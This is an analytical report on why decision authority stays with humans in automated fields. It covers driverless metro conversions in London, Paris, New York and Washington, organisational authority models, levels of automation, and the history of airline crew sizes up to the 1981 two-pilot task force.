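# Domains where automated decision authority has stayed contested for decades

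## What it means for a decision to stay in human hands

Decision authority is the recognised power to make a decision that takes effect. It is different from the ability to work out what the decision should be. In several fields, machines have been able to do much of that work for decades, while a person has kept the authority. Metro trains, airline cockpits, criminal sentencing, nuclear launch and medical diagnosis all fit this description to some extent.

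London's Victoria line is the simplest example. It opened on 1 September 1968, according to Transport for London's *Victoria line celebrates 50 years of serving London* (2018). Its trains have driven themselves between stations ever since. The driver closes the doors and presses two start buttons, and the train runs to the next station in response to coded impulses in the track, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The Victoria Line*. Every train still carries a driver, though it isn't obvious what the driver is for.

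### Ability, execution and authority

The phrase "the train drives itself" combines three separate facts about the equipment: its capability, its use on an ordinary run, and its authority. The equipment can take the train from one platform to the next, and ordinarily does so without anyone in the cab steering or braking. But it has no authority over when the train leaves. According to Londonist, a website about London, the operator decides when to depart and when to open and close the doors, and takes over if something goes wrong.

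Definitions of automation tend to cover what carries out a task but not who has authority over it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform. A Victoria line train meets that definition between stations, but the definition doesn't cover who may order the train to stop. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the resulting jobs, in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do.

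Software's authority to act is also separate from its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an AI agent's autonomy as something its developers choose. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one can do simple work unsupervised.

### Formal and effective authority

A person has formal authority over a decision when law, contract or procedure assigns it to them. They have effective authority when their judgment can change the outcome and sometimes does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws much the same distinction for firms. It models a superior who has the right to decide and a subordinate who proposes projects, and its term "real authority" is close to what effective authority means here.

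In the model, the superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blind would probably turn out worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore goes through unexamined with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Before the cost of her own effort, the superior can expect

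*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her and *α*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the subordinate's favourite serves her. If *α* is high she loses little by not looking. Overload and urgency both make it harder for her to look, and so shift real authority downwards while the organisation chart stays the same.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, who, unlike machines, have careers to consider. But their algebra also applies to many machines, because it only requires a proposer whose proposals sometimes differ from what an informed superior would choose.

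The model also shows why a low rate of overruling is poor evidence about how much effective authority a person has. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and *α* is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. If the machine always has a proposal (*e* = 1), the person overrules it in *E*(1 − *α*) of cases. Someone who examines every case and agrees with the machine 95% of the time will overrule it in 5% of cases. So will someone who examines one case in ten and disagrees with half of what she sees, although her effective authority is very different.

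An uninformed superior who approves a proposal may be acting sensibly, since she knows what she has not checked. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a failing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that people do this even when other information contradicts the output. The bias leads to omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices make these errors, and neither training nor instructions prevent them. If that is right, telling the remaining person to pay attention will do little to keep their authority effective.

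### In the loop, on the loop, and the ten levels

A person is in the loop if the machine can't act until they approve, and on the loop if the machine acts without waiting but they can intervene. The terms are common in military writing. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, traces one influential version to a 2012 US Department of Defense definition, under which a weapon with a human in the loop needs an operator to select and authorise each specific target. A Victoria line driver is in the loop at the platform and on the loop in the tunnel, all within two minutes.

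Engineers had a finer scale long before that. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a machine that gives no help to one that ignores the human altogether. The table shows a single decision, whether a train should leave the platform, at six of the ten levels.

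| Level | What the machine does | A train at a platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The driver judges the moment and drives off |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A lamp advises leaving; the driver drives off or waits |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The train leaves once the driver presses a button to agree |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time | The train leaves in ten seconds unless the driver presses "hold" |
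| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The train leaves and a screen in the cab reports it |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The train leaves, and nobody aboard can hold it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for authority because it changes a driver's inaction from refusal to consent, even though the equipment and the driver's two seconds of work may be the same. This is the boundary between being in the loop and being on the loop. Automation bias also becomes more serious at level 6, because an inattentive driver no longer has to press anything for the system to act.

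Real jobs don't fit the scale neatly. Departure on the Victoria line is closest to level 5, but the driver chooses when to leave without a suggestion from the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly addresses this by dividing a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A court that uses a risk assessment instrument, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court, has automated much of the analysis but left the choice with a judge. In the metro example, the driver makes the choice and the train carries it out automatically.

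A critique on STS Roundtable objects that a single ladder, even with the stages added, implies that more automation always means less human control and that full automation is the goal. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected, and they still do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the levels from the undersea scale to the driving-automation levels that regulators and industry now rely on, and then to levels for AI agents. The ladder is useful for describing where a decision sits, but it doesn't explain why a decision has stayed there for fifty years.

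### Contested and normalized

Delegation to a machine is contested when it is technically available but people still refuse it, reverse it, legislate against it or bargain over it. It is normalized when users, workers and regulators treat it as ordinary and no longer dispute it.

On a Victoria line train, automatic running between stations is now normal, but taking the driver out of the cab is still contested. When a London mayoral candidate proposed automating the whole Tube in early 2026, the Rail, Maritime and Transport union (RMT) threatened "mass industrial action", according to Bennett's *Union warns of industrial action over driverless Tube trains*. The drivers' union Aslef had vowed in 2014 to "go to war" over the same idea, according to the BBC's *No driverless Tubes, London mayor says*.

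### Four explanations and what each predicts

Those threats suggest one explanation, that unions keep the person in place. If so, the person should last longest where an organised workforce can stop the service, and should be absent from new systems that never had such a workforce. Removal should follow fairly soon after a buyout or a lost strike.

Liability is a different sort of reason for keeping a person in charge. Someone has to answer for a bad outcome, and a machine can't be sued, struck off or jailed. On this account, a person keeps the decision as long as the law or a professional body holds a named individual responsible, and loses it once a manufacturer or operating company accepts the blame. A milder version is that people don't want to hand over decisions they will have to answer for. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of software developers, hypothesizes that the more accountable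 developers are for a task, the less AI autonomy they will accept, because autonomy leaves them less able to check the work. That hypothesis concerns what workers will tolerate, but in medicine the demands of courts and insurers probably matter more.

The symbolic explanation is that people want a human to decide because of what the act expresses, as when a judge passes sentence in open court. It predicts that a more accurate machine will change few minds, that the person can lose almost all effective authority and still keep the title, and that jobs out of public view will be automated first. It is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because it is easy to credit symbolism with whatever the other three fail to explain.

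The last explanation is that people refuse to delegate a decision when an error would be catastrophic and irreversible. If so, the worst case should matter more than the average one, and a good safety record should count for little. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether an action can be undone, which is a property of the action, from whether a human must approve it, which is a design choice. The two can vary separately, so one can test the explanation by looking for irreversible actions that no human approves. Driverless metros are a candidate, because a fatal collision cannot be undone and no one aboard approves each departure. Either the explanation applies only to harms much larger than a single train collision, or a low probability of disaster matters more than its supporters allow.

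### Duller explanations

All four of these are interesting, which is a reason for some suspicion. Three rivals need no theory about how people feel about machines.

A decision may have stayed with a person because the machine was not good enough. Driving between stations is only part of a train driver's job, and a system that can do that may still be useless when there is smoke in the tunnel. If this is the reason, we would expect the machine to replace the person soon after it can handle the hard cases, whatever unions or courts think.

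Conversion may have cost too much. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, put the price at billions of pounds per line. According to The Independent, his advice was that conversion is most practicable when a line upgrade includes new trains, new signalling and platform edge doors together. If so, the person should stay until the old equipment is replaced, and newly built systems should operate without one from the start. The RMT also argues from cost, with a figure of about £20 billion for three lines. The union has an incentive to quote a large number, but the number could still be right. The effects of cost and union power are also hard to separate, because a long strike is one of the costs of converting.

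The driver may instead have stayed because keeping one was cheap. *LONDON’S NEW VICTORIA LINE*, an August 1968 newspaper report in Papers Past, lists lower staff costs among the benefits of automatic operation and adds that each train has only one operator. Automation therefore saved some labour with the driver still aboard, and removing the driver would have saved only one more wage per train. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have defended the job on principle, and it implies that the driver goes when that wage becomes large compared with other costs.

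### Testing them with a handful of cases

The most informative comparison is between places that have the same technology but different outcomes. If two cities can buy the same signalling and only one removes its train drivers, the quality of the signalling can't explain the difference. Researchers can then examine other differences between the cities, such as their unions, their laws and the price of conversion.

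Paris converted Line 1 of its Metro to driverless running and London has converted nothing comparable, but the contrast is not a clean test of the power of London's unions because the two systems differ physically. Verdict reports that the platforms on Line 1 were at much the same level, while the height of London's platforms and their distance from the train vary from station to station. London's deputy mayor for transport, Seb Dance, told the city's assembly that deep Tube lines would need walkways and emergency access points, and therefore wider tunnels, as Enfield Dispatch reports. Paris did not have this problem, and its conversion still took well over a decade. The same control system could therefore cost the two cities very different amounts to put into use. Dance was defending a decision not to convert, and his account needs checking against engineering estimates.

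Other comparisons fail for simpler reasons. TfL (2026) expects a strike by Tube drivers, scheduled to begin on 26 November 2026, to disrupt every Underground line, but expects normal service on the Docklands Light Railway, whose trains have no driver. TfL also expects buses and trams to run, since their drivers are not on strike, so normal service on the Docklands Light Railway does not show that automation weakens a union's leverage.

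Comparing one place before and after a change avoids some of these differences, since the tunnels and the legal system stay the same. Its weakness is that other things also change, and a wage rise, an accident and a new contract can all fall within the same few years.

A handful of cases can refute a claim that something is necessary or sufficient. A field that kept the person without a union would show that unions are not necessary, and one that removed the person despite a strong union would show that they are not sufficient. But the cases can't measure how much each cause contributes, because there are seven candidate explanations, counting the rivals, for only seven cases, and several explanations apply to the same case. An airline cockpit has unions, liability and catastrophic stakes, so the fact that it still has two pilots is little evidence of which cause is responsible.

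Studying only the jobs that kept a human would make this worse. A feature can explain survival only if it is less common among the jobs that vanished, and a list of survivors cannot show that. If all ten surviving jobs had unions, but so did nine of ten that vanished, unions would explain little about why jobs survived. Lift operators, for example, could strike, but their job still disappeared.

This report therefore compares five surviving cases with two in which resistance gave way. The five are metro drivers, pilots, judges, people who order nuclear launches, and physicians who sign off on diagnoses. In each, machines have been able to do much of the work for decades, an identifiable person still holds formal authority, and people still dispute the arrangement. The cases differ in how much harm an error can do, since a wrong diagnosis harms one patient and a wrong launch could kill millions.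 They also differ in bargaining power, since metro drivers can strike, which judges cannot. The other two cases are lift operators and sports officials, who were removed or lost the final say after long resistance.

The cases were chosen with their outcomes already known, and two losses are a small sample of all the jobs that machines have taken over. The choice is also biased toward losses that people fought. Where workers and the public gave up a decision without an argument, newspapers and courts had little to record, yet those cases are the most likely to show that a feature such as liability or public unease was present and made no difference.

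## Metro trains that can drive themselves and still carry drivers

Metro operators buy similar control equipment from a small number of firms but staff their trains very differently. By the end of 2018, Thales and Siemens had equipped more than half of the world's driverless metro track, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020). The report comes from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), whose members include operators, public authorities and manufacturers. Much the same signalling also works with a driver aboard. The rail consultants Klemenz and Norrenbrock estimated in *Automated Metros* (2014) that train control costs about 5% more for a line with attendants than for one with drivers, and that running with nobody aboard adds another 10%. The price of signalling is therefore unlikely to be the reason a new line uses drivers.

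### How a train drives itself

Automatic train protection (ATP) keeps trains apart and within the speed limit. It prevents two trains from occupying the same section of track and lets a train through a junction only when the signalling has locked a safe route, according to the Washington rulebook quoted in the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026). The driver still drives the train, and ATP overrides the driver only by braking when the train passes a red signal or goes too fast.

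Automatic train operation (ATO) controls the motors and brakes to drive the train to the next platform and stop it there, within the limits that ATP enforces. If ATO drives the train too fast, ATP brakes it.

Communications-based train control (CBTC) is a newer way of locating trains and keeping them apart. Older signalling divides the track into fixed blocks and admits one train to each, so a train that has almost left a long block still holds up the one behind. CBTC replaces this with a radio exchange, which RATP (2016), the company that runs the Paris Metro, sets out roughly as follows:

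1. A computer on each train transmits the train's position.
2. A zone computer, connected to the equipment that sets the points, works out how far each train can safely go and sends it that limit, which engineers call its movement authority.
3. The on-board computer converts the limit into a speed profile, the highest speed at each point from which the train could still stop in time.
4. The exchange repeats continuously, so the limit moves forward as the train in front does.

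The speed profile is simple in outline. Ignoring gradients, delays and safety margins, a train that brakes at *a* metres per second squared and is *d* metres from its limit can travel at no more than

*v* = √(2*ad*)

With *a* = 1, that is about 51 km/h at 100 metres from the limit and 36 km/h at 50 metres. The gap between trains then depends on braking distance plus a margin instead of the length of a block, so more trains fit on the line. This can all work with a driver in the cab, since the zone computer determines how far a train may go and a person can still decide when it leaves.

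### The driver's job at each grade

The international standard for urban rail sorts lines into Grades of Automation (GoA) by who or what does each task. The examples below come from *Potential Benefits and Obstacles of Implementing Driverless Train Operation* (Powell, Fraszczyk and colleagues, 2016), a study of the Tyne and Wear Metro in north-east England.

| Grade | Starting and stopping | Closing the doors | Dealing with disruption | Example |
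|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, without ATP | Driver | Driver | Trams in the street |
| GoA1 | Driver, with ATP | Driver | Driver | Tyne and Wear Metro |
| GoA2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver | Paris Line 3 |
| GoA3 | Automatic | Attendant | Attendant | Docklands Light Railway |
| GoA4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, with staff in a control centre | Dubai Metro |

The standard counts starting as automatic at GoA2, although a Victoria line train does not leave until its driver presses the buttons.

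At GoA2 the driver watches the track ahead, supervises passengers getting on and off, monitors the train and handles emergencies, according to Klemenz and Norrenbrock. This work rarely has a visible effect, but Mick Whelan, general secretary of the drivers' union Aslef, described an exception in Railway Technology. In March 2012 a small child slipped between a Jubilee line train and the platform at Finchley Road in London, and the automatic equipment gave the all-clear to leave. In a clear case of effective authority, the driver made a last visual check and saw a hand reaching up from the track. Nigel Holness of London Underground replied that a driverless network would be designed differently, so the two can't be compared. His objection is reasonable, because the incident supports platform doors about as well as it supports drivers.

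The driver also takes over when the equipment fails. On the evening of 18 February 2026, a train at Capitol South station in Washington stopped receiving speed commands from the track. After about fifteen minutes of fault-finding, a controller let the operator cut out ATP and drive by hand. Washington's rules then require passengers to get off, the train to keep to 15 mph, and the controller to reserve the track ahead. The operator and controller followed these rules for the first train. Three more trains lost their commands at the same platform within about the next half-hour. The WMSC found that controllers reserved the track for each of them but did not tell the operators to unload or slow down. Two days later another Washington train, also with ATP cut out, passed a red signal, and the commission lists the operator's speed among the causes. A person in the cab can get a stranded train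 moving, while a GoA4 train might have to wait for staff to arrive. But that person is needed most when the main safeguard is off and a driving mistake is more likely to cause an accident.

Evacuation is the last of the duties and perhaps the hardest to give up. Klemenz and Norrenbrock argue that a person aboard does nothing for the safety of the system itself but could make passengers significantly safer in an emergency. On a GoA4 line, passengers rely on announcements from the control centre. They sometimes leave the train without help from staff, often enough that UITP has published its members' experience of these "spontaneous evacuations". Jarrett Walker, a transit planner quoted by Railway Technology, argues instead that a controller with cameras is likely to have a better view of the whole emergency than a driver at one end of the train.

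The grades describe what a line can do, and some operators staff their trains more heavily than the grade requires. Community of Metros' *Unattended Train Operation* found that some GoA4 lines put an attendant on every train anyway, for reasons such as customer service, and calls this "Attended GoA4". On the Docklands Light Railway, the attendant closes the doors, so the train can't run without one.

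### From the Victoria line to Paris Line 1

The Post Office Railway, which opened in 1927, carried letters and parcels under London on trains with no staff aboard, decades before passenger trains drove themselves. Powell and colleagues recount that operators in London, New York, Paris, Moscow, Stockholm and Barcelona tried automatic driving in passenger service in the early 1960s, and that London's Victoria line became the first complete line to use it in 1968. San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) opened in 1972 with automatic driving in its original design but, like the Victoria line, put an operator aboard every train.

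Kobe's Port Island Line in Japan, which opened in 1981, was the first passenger metro with no staff aboard. Lille followed in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 with attendants in place of drivers. Copenhagen opened a fully driverless metro with ordinary steel-wheeled trains in 2002, which made it harder to dismiss driverless metros as little more than airport shuttles. Many of the early systems had been short lines with small trains on rubber tyres.

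All of these lines were new. Existing lines were converted to driverless operation much later. Powell and colleagues date the conversion of Nuremberg's U2, which opened in 1984, to 2010, and that of Paris Line 1, which opened in 1900, to 2011. UITP gives 2009 and 2012. The sources may disagree because conversion can be gradual. RATP put its first driverless trains on Line 1 while manual ones were still running, and planned to withdraw the last manual trains by the end of 2012.

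### New lines and converted lines

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one GoA4 line, up from 13 in 2000, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). About 116 of the world's 831 metro lines (14%) were GoA4, and they covered 2,279 km, or 11% of total metro length. The figure for automated length depends on what counts as a metro. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports that a study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger found only 1,686 km for the same year.

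That count includes both new and converted lines, but earlier lists include few conversions. Powell and colleagues listed roughly fifty driverless lines in 2016, of which only Nuremberg's U2 and Paris Line 1 had opened long before as ordinary lines with drivers. In 2018 UITP expected conversions, all of them in Europe, to supply under 7% of growth over the following decade. Its list of confirmed projects included Paris Line 4 and lines in Brussels, Glasgow, Lyon, Marseille and Vienna. Metro Madrid is now converting its Line 6, according to UITP's *Complex Metro Projects* (2026).

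Opening a line without drivers is much easier than removing them from an existing one, but even new track often opens with drivers. UITP's *Automated metros* calls automation "the option to chose" [sic] for new lines. Yet judging by UITP's own statistics, the world added a little over 3,100 km of metro between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, of which just under 1,000 km was driverless. Some of the rest must have been extensions of lines that already had drivers. In mainland China, 45% of the urban rail length that opened in the first half of 2026 was fully automated, according to national metro association figures reported in IT之家's *全自动无人驾驶地铁加速普及* (2026). Both shares should be higher if drivers remain only because old lines are expensive to convert.

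### What an operator gains by removing the driver

The best evidence on staffing comes from *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, a survey of operators in two international benchmarking groups. Its data from 23 lines suggested that unattended operation could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The saving in wages was less certain, because some operators pay the remaining staff more. Automated lines ran as many as 42 trains an hour, one every 86 seconds. Seven metros reported higher capital costs, and two had estimated their annual return on the investment at 10% to 15%.

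These numbers look good for automation, but they come from operators that chose it, presumably where the case was strongest, and there are only two estimates of the return. Sources also tend to quote the top of the staffing range without the bottom. METRO Magazine's *The case for driverless trains by the numbers* (2015), for example, relayed a 70% saving in staff without mentioning a lower figure.

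Automatic driving at GoA2 provides much of the benefit with a driver still on board, including consistent speeds, closer spacing and quicker recovery from delays. GoA4 removes the need for a driver, so running twice as many half-length trains adds little to the wage bill. Powell and colleagues think this suits lightly used networks and is unlikely to make much difference on busy lines that already run long trains at high frequency all day. Politicians usually want to convert the busy lines, but a driver in London or Paris may carry several hundred passengers, so the wage per passenger is small.

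An operator has to weigh that gain against the cost of securing the track. Powell and colleagues found the Tyne and Wear Metro a poor candidate because most of it runs at ground level and part of it shares track with main-line trains. On underground lines the equivalent expense is usually platform doors. In UITP's 2018 count, 77% of stations on driverless lines had them, and most of the others presumably relied on sensors that detect a person on the track. *Operational Impacts of Platform Doors in Metros* (Barron, Canavan and colleagues, 2018) found that the doors lengthen each stop but help operations overall, mainly by preventing incidents that cause delays. An operator can install them and keep its drivers, so the lives they save are not a benefit of removing drivers.

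### Paris

Line 1 was close to an ideal candidate. In *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, Hawkins (2020) compares it with London and notes that it runs through shallow tunnels that hold both tracks, with short distances between stations and mostly straight platforms. The project cost about €600 million, according to Railway Technology, and Hawkins gives a reported payback period of 15 years.

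RATP also moved Line 1's drivers to other lines or into supervisory jobs instead of dismissing them. It could do this because it was converting only one line of a large network, 90% of which ran at GoA2 with a driver in every cab, so it could absorb that line's drivers as others retired. It could not do the same if it converted every line at once, which is roughly what London's politicians have proposed.

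The Paris unions were strong, but they did not stop the conversion. They may have raised its cost or slowed it down, and the €600 million figure doesn't show how much, if any, was spent on securing their agreement. RATP had also run Line 14 without drivers since 1998, so its staff had years of experience with a driverless line before it converted Line 1, and no driver had lost a job to Line 14.

### London

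Boris Johnson promised "train captains" like those on the Docklands Light Railway when he ran for re-election as mayor in 2012, partly to reduce the impact of strikes. Bob Crow, the RMT's leader, called the plan a "lethal gamble with passenger safety". Johnson returned to the idea as prime minister in 2020, when the pandemic had emptied the Tube and Transport for London (TfL) needed a bailout. He wanted to make driverless trains a condition of the bailout, according to the BBC's *Driverless trains 'poor value' says leaked TfL study*. His transport secretary then listed faster progress on them among the government's demands, according to City AM's *Driverless Tube trains would cost £7bn, report shows*.

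TfL had written a business case that August, and it leaked to Aslef in October. Fully automating the Underground would cost over £7 billion, or £5.6 billion after extra revenue and lower running costs, according to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. The planners thought automation was reasonable value only as part of a larger upgrade of a line and its trains.

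TfL's planners concluded that, because of the deep lines' narrow tunnels and uneven platforms, each train would still need an attendant, less qualified than a driver, to deal with passengers and faults. This would cancel most of the saving in staff. They also expected slower journeys, because trains would have to wait at every stop for platform doors and gap fillers to open and close. Automating even the Waterloo & City line, with four platforms and five trains, was projected to lose money, although it had large non-financial benefits.

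TfL had a stake in the answer because it was bargaining with a government that wanted the opposite conclusion, and a drivers' union circulated the document. But Powell and colleagues, who were not involved in that dispute, had reached a similar conclusion about the Tyne and Wear Metro four years earlier, and the tunnels are as narrow as TfL says.

The Docklands Light Railway, one of the world's best-known driverless railways, serves an open platform at Bank, in the middle of the City. TfL regards running driverless trains into an open platform as unacceptable for the Tube. According to Hawkins, the railway holds "grandfather rights" to a method of operation that dates from the mid-1980s, when it was a small demonstration project. As it has grown busier, attendants on crowded sections have begun to work from the control panel at the front of the train at peak times, though nobody called a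 strike to demand this.

The argument returned in 2026, when Laila Cunningham, Reform UK's candidate for mayor, put the cost of automating the whole Underground above £20 billion and the damage from a day's strike at £50 million to £100 million in *Sadiq Khan has let the unions run London and everyone knows it*. TfL's figure of £7 billion was lower partly because it came on top of planned upgrades, Aslef's Finn Brennan told The Independent. The RMT's drivers struck on 2 and 4 June 2026 and announced eight more 24-hour walkouts between 26 November and the following February, according to IBTimes UK's *Black Friday Tube Strike Puts London's Christmas Shopping Season at Risk* (2026). On Cunningham's figures, automation would cost as much as 200 to 400 strike days, so at ten a year it would have to prevent every strike for 20 to 40 years to cover its cost, leaving aside wages saved and interest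 paid.

Automation probably wouldn't prevent every strike. Railway Technology pointed out in 2012 that Docklands attendants also belong to unions and have been willing to strike. They had no part in the November dispute, which was about a voluntary four-day week for Tube drivers, not automation. Aslef had accepted the offer and told its members to work as usual, according to Anews' *London Underground drivers to launch 24-hour strike* (2026), and TfL expected most Underground services to run, with disruption. A second union that stays at work can also keep trains moving, at no capital cost.

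### New York

New York's dispute is about whether subway trains need a second crew member. Most carry an operator, who drives, and a conductor, who works the doors. In *The Track to Fiscal Stability*, a brief for the Citizens Budget Commission, Armlovich (2021) proposed one-person crews as part of reforms that could save the city's transit agency up to $2.9 billion a year by 2024. The transit workers' union wants to keep both jobs. In 2025 the state legislature passed a bill to require two-person crews on most trains, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December.

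Conductors kept their jobs after the veto, but the agency can try again to cut those jobs through collective bargaining each time a contract expires. Removing the conductor, much as airlines removed the flight engineer, would still leave one qualified person at the front of the train.

This case fits the union explanation best. One-person operation needs no walkways or wider tunnels, and London's Victoria line has run that way since it opened. New York's trains are long and some of its platforms curve, so a single operator would have trouble seeing every door, but cameras can solve much of that problem. The remaining obstacle is largely union bargaining.

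### Washington

Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with automatic driving and an operator in the cab. In June 2009 the signalling failed to detect a stationary Red Line train, and another Red Line train ran into it, killing eight passengers and the operator of the moving train. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) then switched every line to manual driving.

That response was odd because train detection is part of protection, which operators also rely on when they drive by hand. WMATA withdrew automatic driving, which had correctly followed the commands it received, and repaired detection separately. The withdrawal made some sense as a precaution, because a person at the controls may react sooner to something ahead. But after one accident, WMATA had reversed a delegation that had been ordinary for three decades. Automatic driving returned to some Red Line trains in 2015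 and reached all lines only in the summer of 2025, according to Washingtonian's *DC's Metro Wants to Install Platform Doors and Run Fully Automated Trains*. In the meantime, Paris converted Line 1 to driverless operation.

In April 2026 WMATA's board approved a $913 million plan to fully automate the Red Line and fit platform doors at 20 of its 27 stations, with completion in 2032 at the earliest. Trains had hit ten people that year before the vote, killing seven. Ryan (2026) reports in *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* that WMATA also hopes to reduce human error, which its documents describe as hard to mitigate with the present design.

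Local 689 of the Amalgamated Transit Union, which represents about 8,500 WMATA employees, opposes the plan. Its president, Raymond Jackson, complained that the agency had gone ahead without talking to the union, according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*. The union accepts the platform doors but objects to removing operators, and argues that WMATA should first deal with more than $15 billion of backlogged and projected repairs. The union's *Union Critical of WMATA Plan to Ignore State of Good Repair* also points to trains that overrun stations and says that operators belong "in the cab".

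Randy Clarke, WMATA's general manager, said the plan was not meant to get rid of employees and noted that driverless systems elsewhere often carry attendants or security staff. He had reason to be conciliatory, because Maryland's lower house had passed a bill that would let the governor withhold 35% of the state's Metro funding if WMATA failed to mitigate job losses from automation. Clarke promised to abide by the bill. If it becomes law, removing operators without mitigating the job losses could cost WMATA that funding even if the union doesn't strike.

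The union did not stop the vote, but a lack of money could still stop the plan, which depends on federal funding. WMATA's head of planning told the board that this would be the first grant for a project of its type.

### Whether the unions explain it

Unions feature in the London and Washington disputes, but a metro can also keep its drivers for decades without union pressure. China has 43% of the world's metro length and no independent trade unions, yet fully automated lines made up less than 16% of its urban rail by mid-2026. Most of its trains therefore have drivers. Many Chinese lines date from before 2017, when the country opened its first driverless line with domestic technology, and low wages may have made drivers cheap to keep.

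The case for converting a metro line to driverless trains seems to depend less on its tunnels than on how many trains and platforms the operator must alter for each passenger who benefits. In London, TfL's planners found the weakest case for conversion on the older sub-surface lines, such as the District and Metropolitan, even though these run in shallow double-track tunnels like those of Paris Line 1. Several of their branches also share platforms with other types of train, which rules out platform doors. The deep and narrow Victoria line had a stronger case than the Piccadilly because it has a small fleet and few platforms for the number of people it carries.

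Unions can also raise the cost of converting without striking. If an operator has to guarantee jobs or keep attendants aboard, it saves less money, and an accountant will then report that conversion doesn't pay. TfL's planners justified having attendants by citing the tunnels and platforms. That seems right for the deep lines, but some planners may also have had the unions in mind.

The London strikes don't show whether unions are the reason trains still have drivers. They show that drivers have bargaining power, which they would also have if conversion were impossible for engineering reasons. Better evidence would be a line where conversion was clearly worth the money and management dropped it because of the union. London's own figures didn't justify its plan, Washington's board went ahead over the union's objection, and RATP converted Line 1 with its unions still in place. New York comes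 closest, but the job at stake there is the conductor's rather than the driver's.

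## Airline cockpits and the second pilot

According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a 1950s cockpit could hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines have since removed all but the two pilots, and the argument now is whether an airliner needs both at the controls for the whole flight.

### What the automation does and what the pilots decide

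Pilots normally take off by hand and engage the autopilot within a few minutes. It follows the route the crew loaded into the flight computer and climbs or descends to the altitude they select, while the autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold the chosen speed. For an automatic landing, the autopilot follows two radio beams from the runway, one marking the centreline and the other the descent path. Just above the ground, it raises the nose to soften the touchdown, and the autothrottle cuts the power. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in June 1965. Pilots still fly most landings themselves and use the automatic system mainly in fog.

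The two pilots decide whether the aircraft is fit to leave, how much fuel to carry, how to get around a storm, whether to abandon an approach and where to go if something breaks. One of them flies while the other monitors, talks to air traffic control and reads the checklists. They usually swap these roles from one flight to the next, so the captain often monitors.

International rules give the captain final authority over the aircraft in flight. US regulations also make the captain directly responsible for its operation and allow the captain to break any flight rule to the extent an emergency requires. The co-pilot has no such authority but can point out errors and take over if the captain collapses. A flight with one pilot would still have a captain, so the dispute is about whether the captain needs another person as a check.

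Automation has already narrowed pilots' authority in some situations. When two aircraft get too close, a collision-avoidance system instructs each crew to climb or descend, and they must normally comply even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. On some newer aircraft the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, while the pilots monitor it and can intervene.

### How the flight engineer lost the third seat

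Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and new navigation equipment later replaced the navigator. The flight engineer's job lasted longer. Engineers sat behind the pilots and managed the fuel, engines, electrical and hydraulic systems, and cabin pressure from a separate panel.

For years US rules required a flight engineer on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test that required manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could do all the work. The DC-9 and the Boeing 737 passed with two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, still got a third crew member onto the 737 at some airlines, including United. By then pilots held many of the engineers' seats, after a long fight between the pilots' and engineers' unions, so ALPA was protecting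 jobs in which its junior members started their careers.

The dispute reached a crisis in 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for two pilots. The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 were due to follow. ALPA argued that a third person shared the workload in an emergency and watched for other aircraft, and it threatened to stop flying nationwide early in 1981. That March, President Reagan appointed a three-member task force on crew complement, chaired by former FAA head John McLucas. ALPA called off the stoppage and agreed to accept the findings.

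The task force reported in July. It concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely, that safety did not justify adding a third person, and that the coming generation of aircraft could also operate with two. It relied partly on accident records, which showed that in about fifteen years of flying, jets with two-person crews had done no worse than jets with three. It also considered workload, because the new cockpits automated much of the engineer's monitoring and put the remaining controls within the pilots' reach. The accident comparison was imperfect, because the two-pilot jets were mostly smaller aircraft on shorter routes, but it used real airline flights, which is not possible today for a single pilot.

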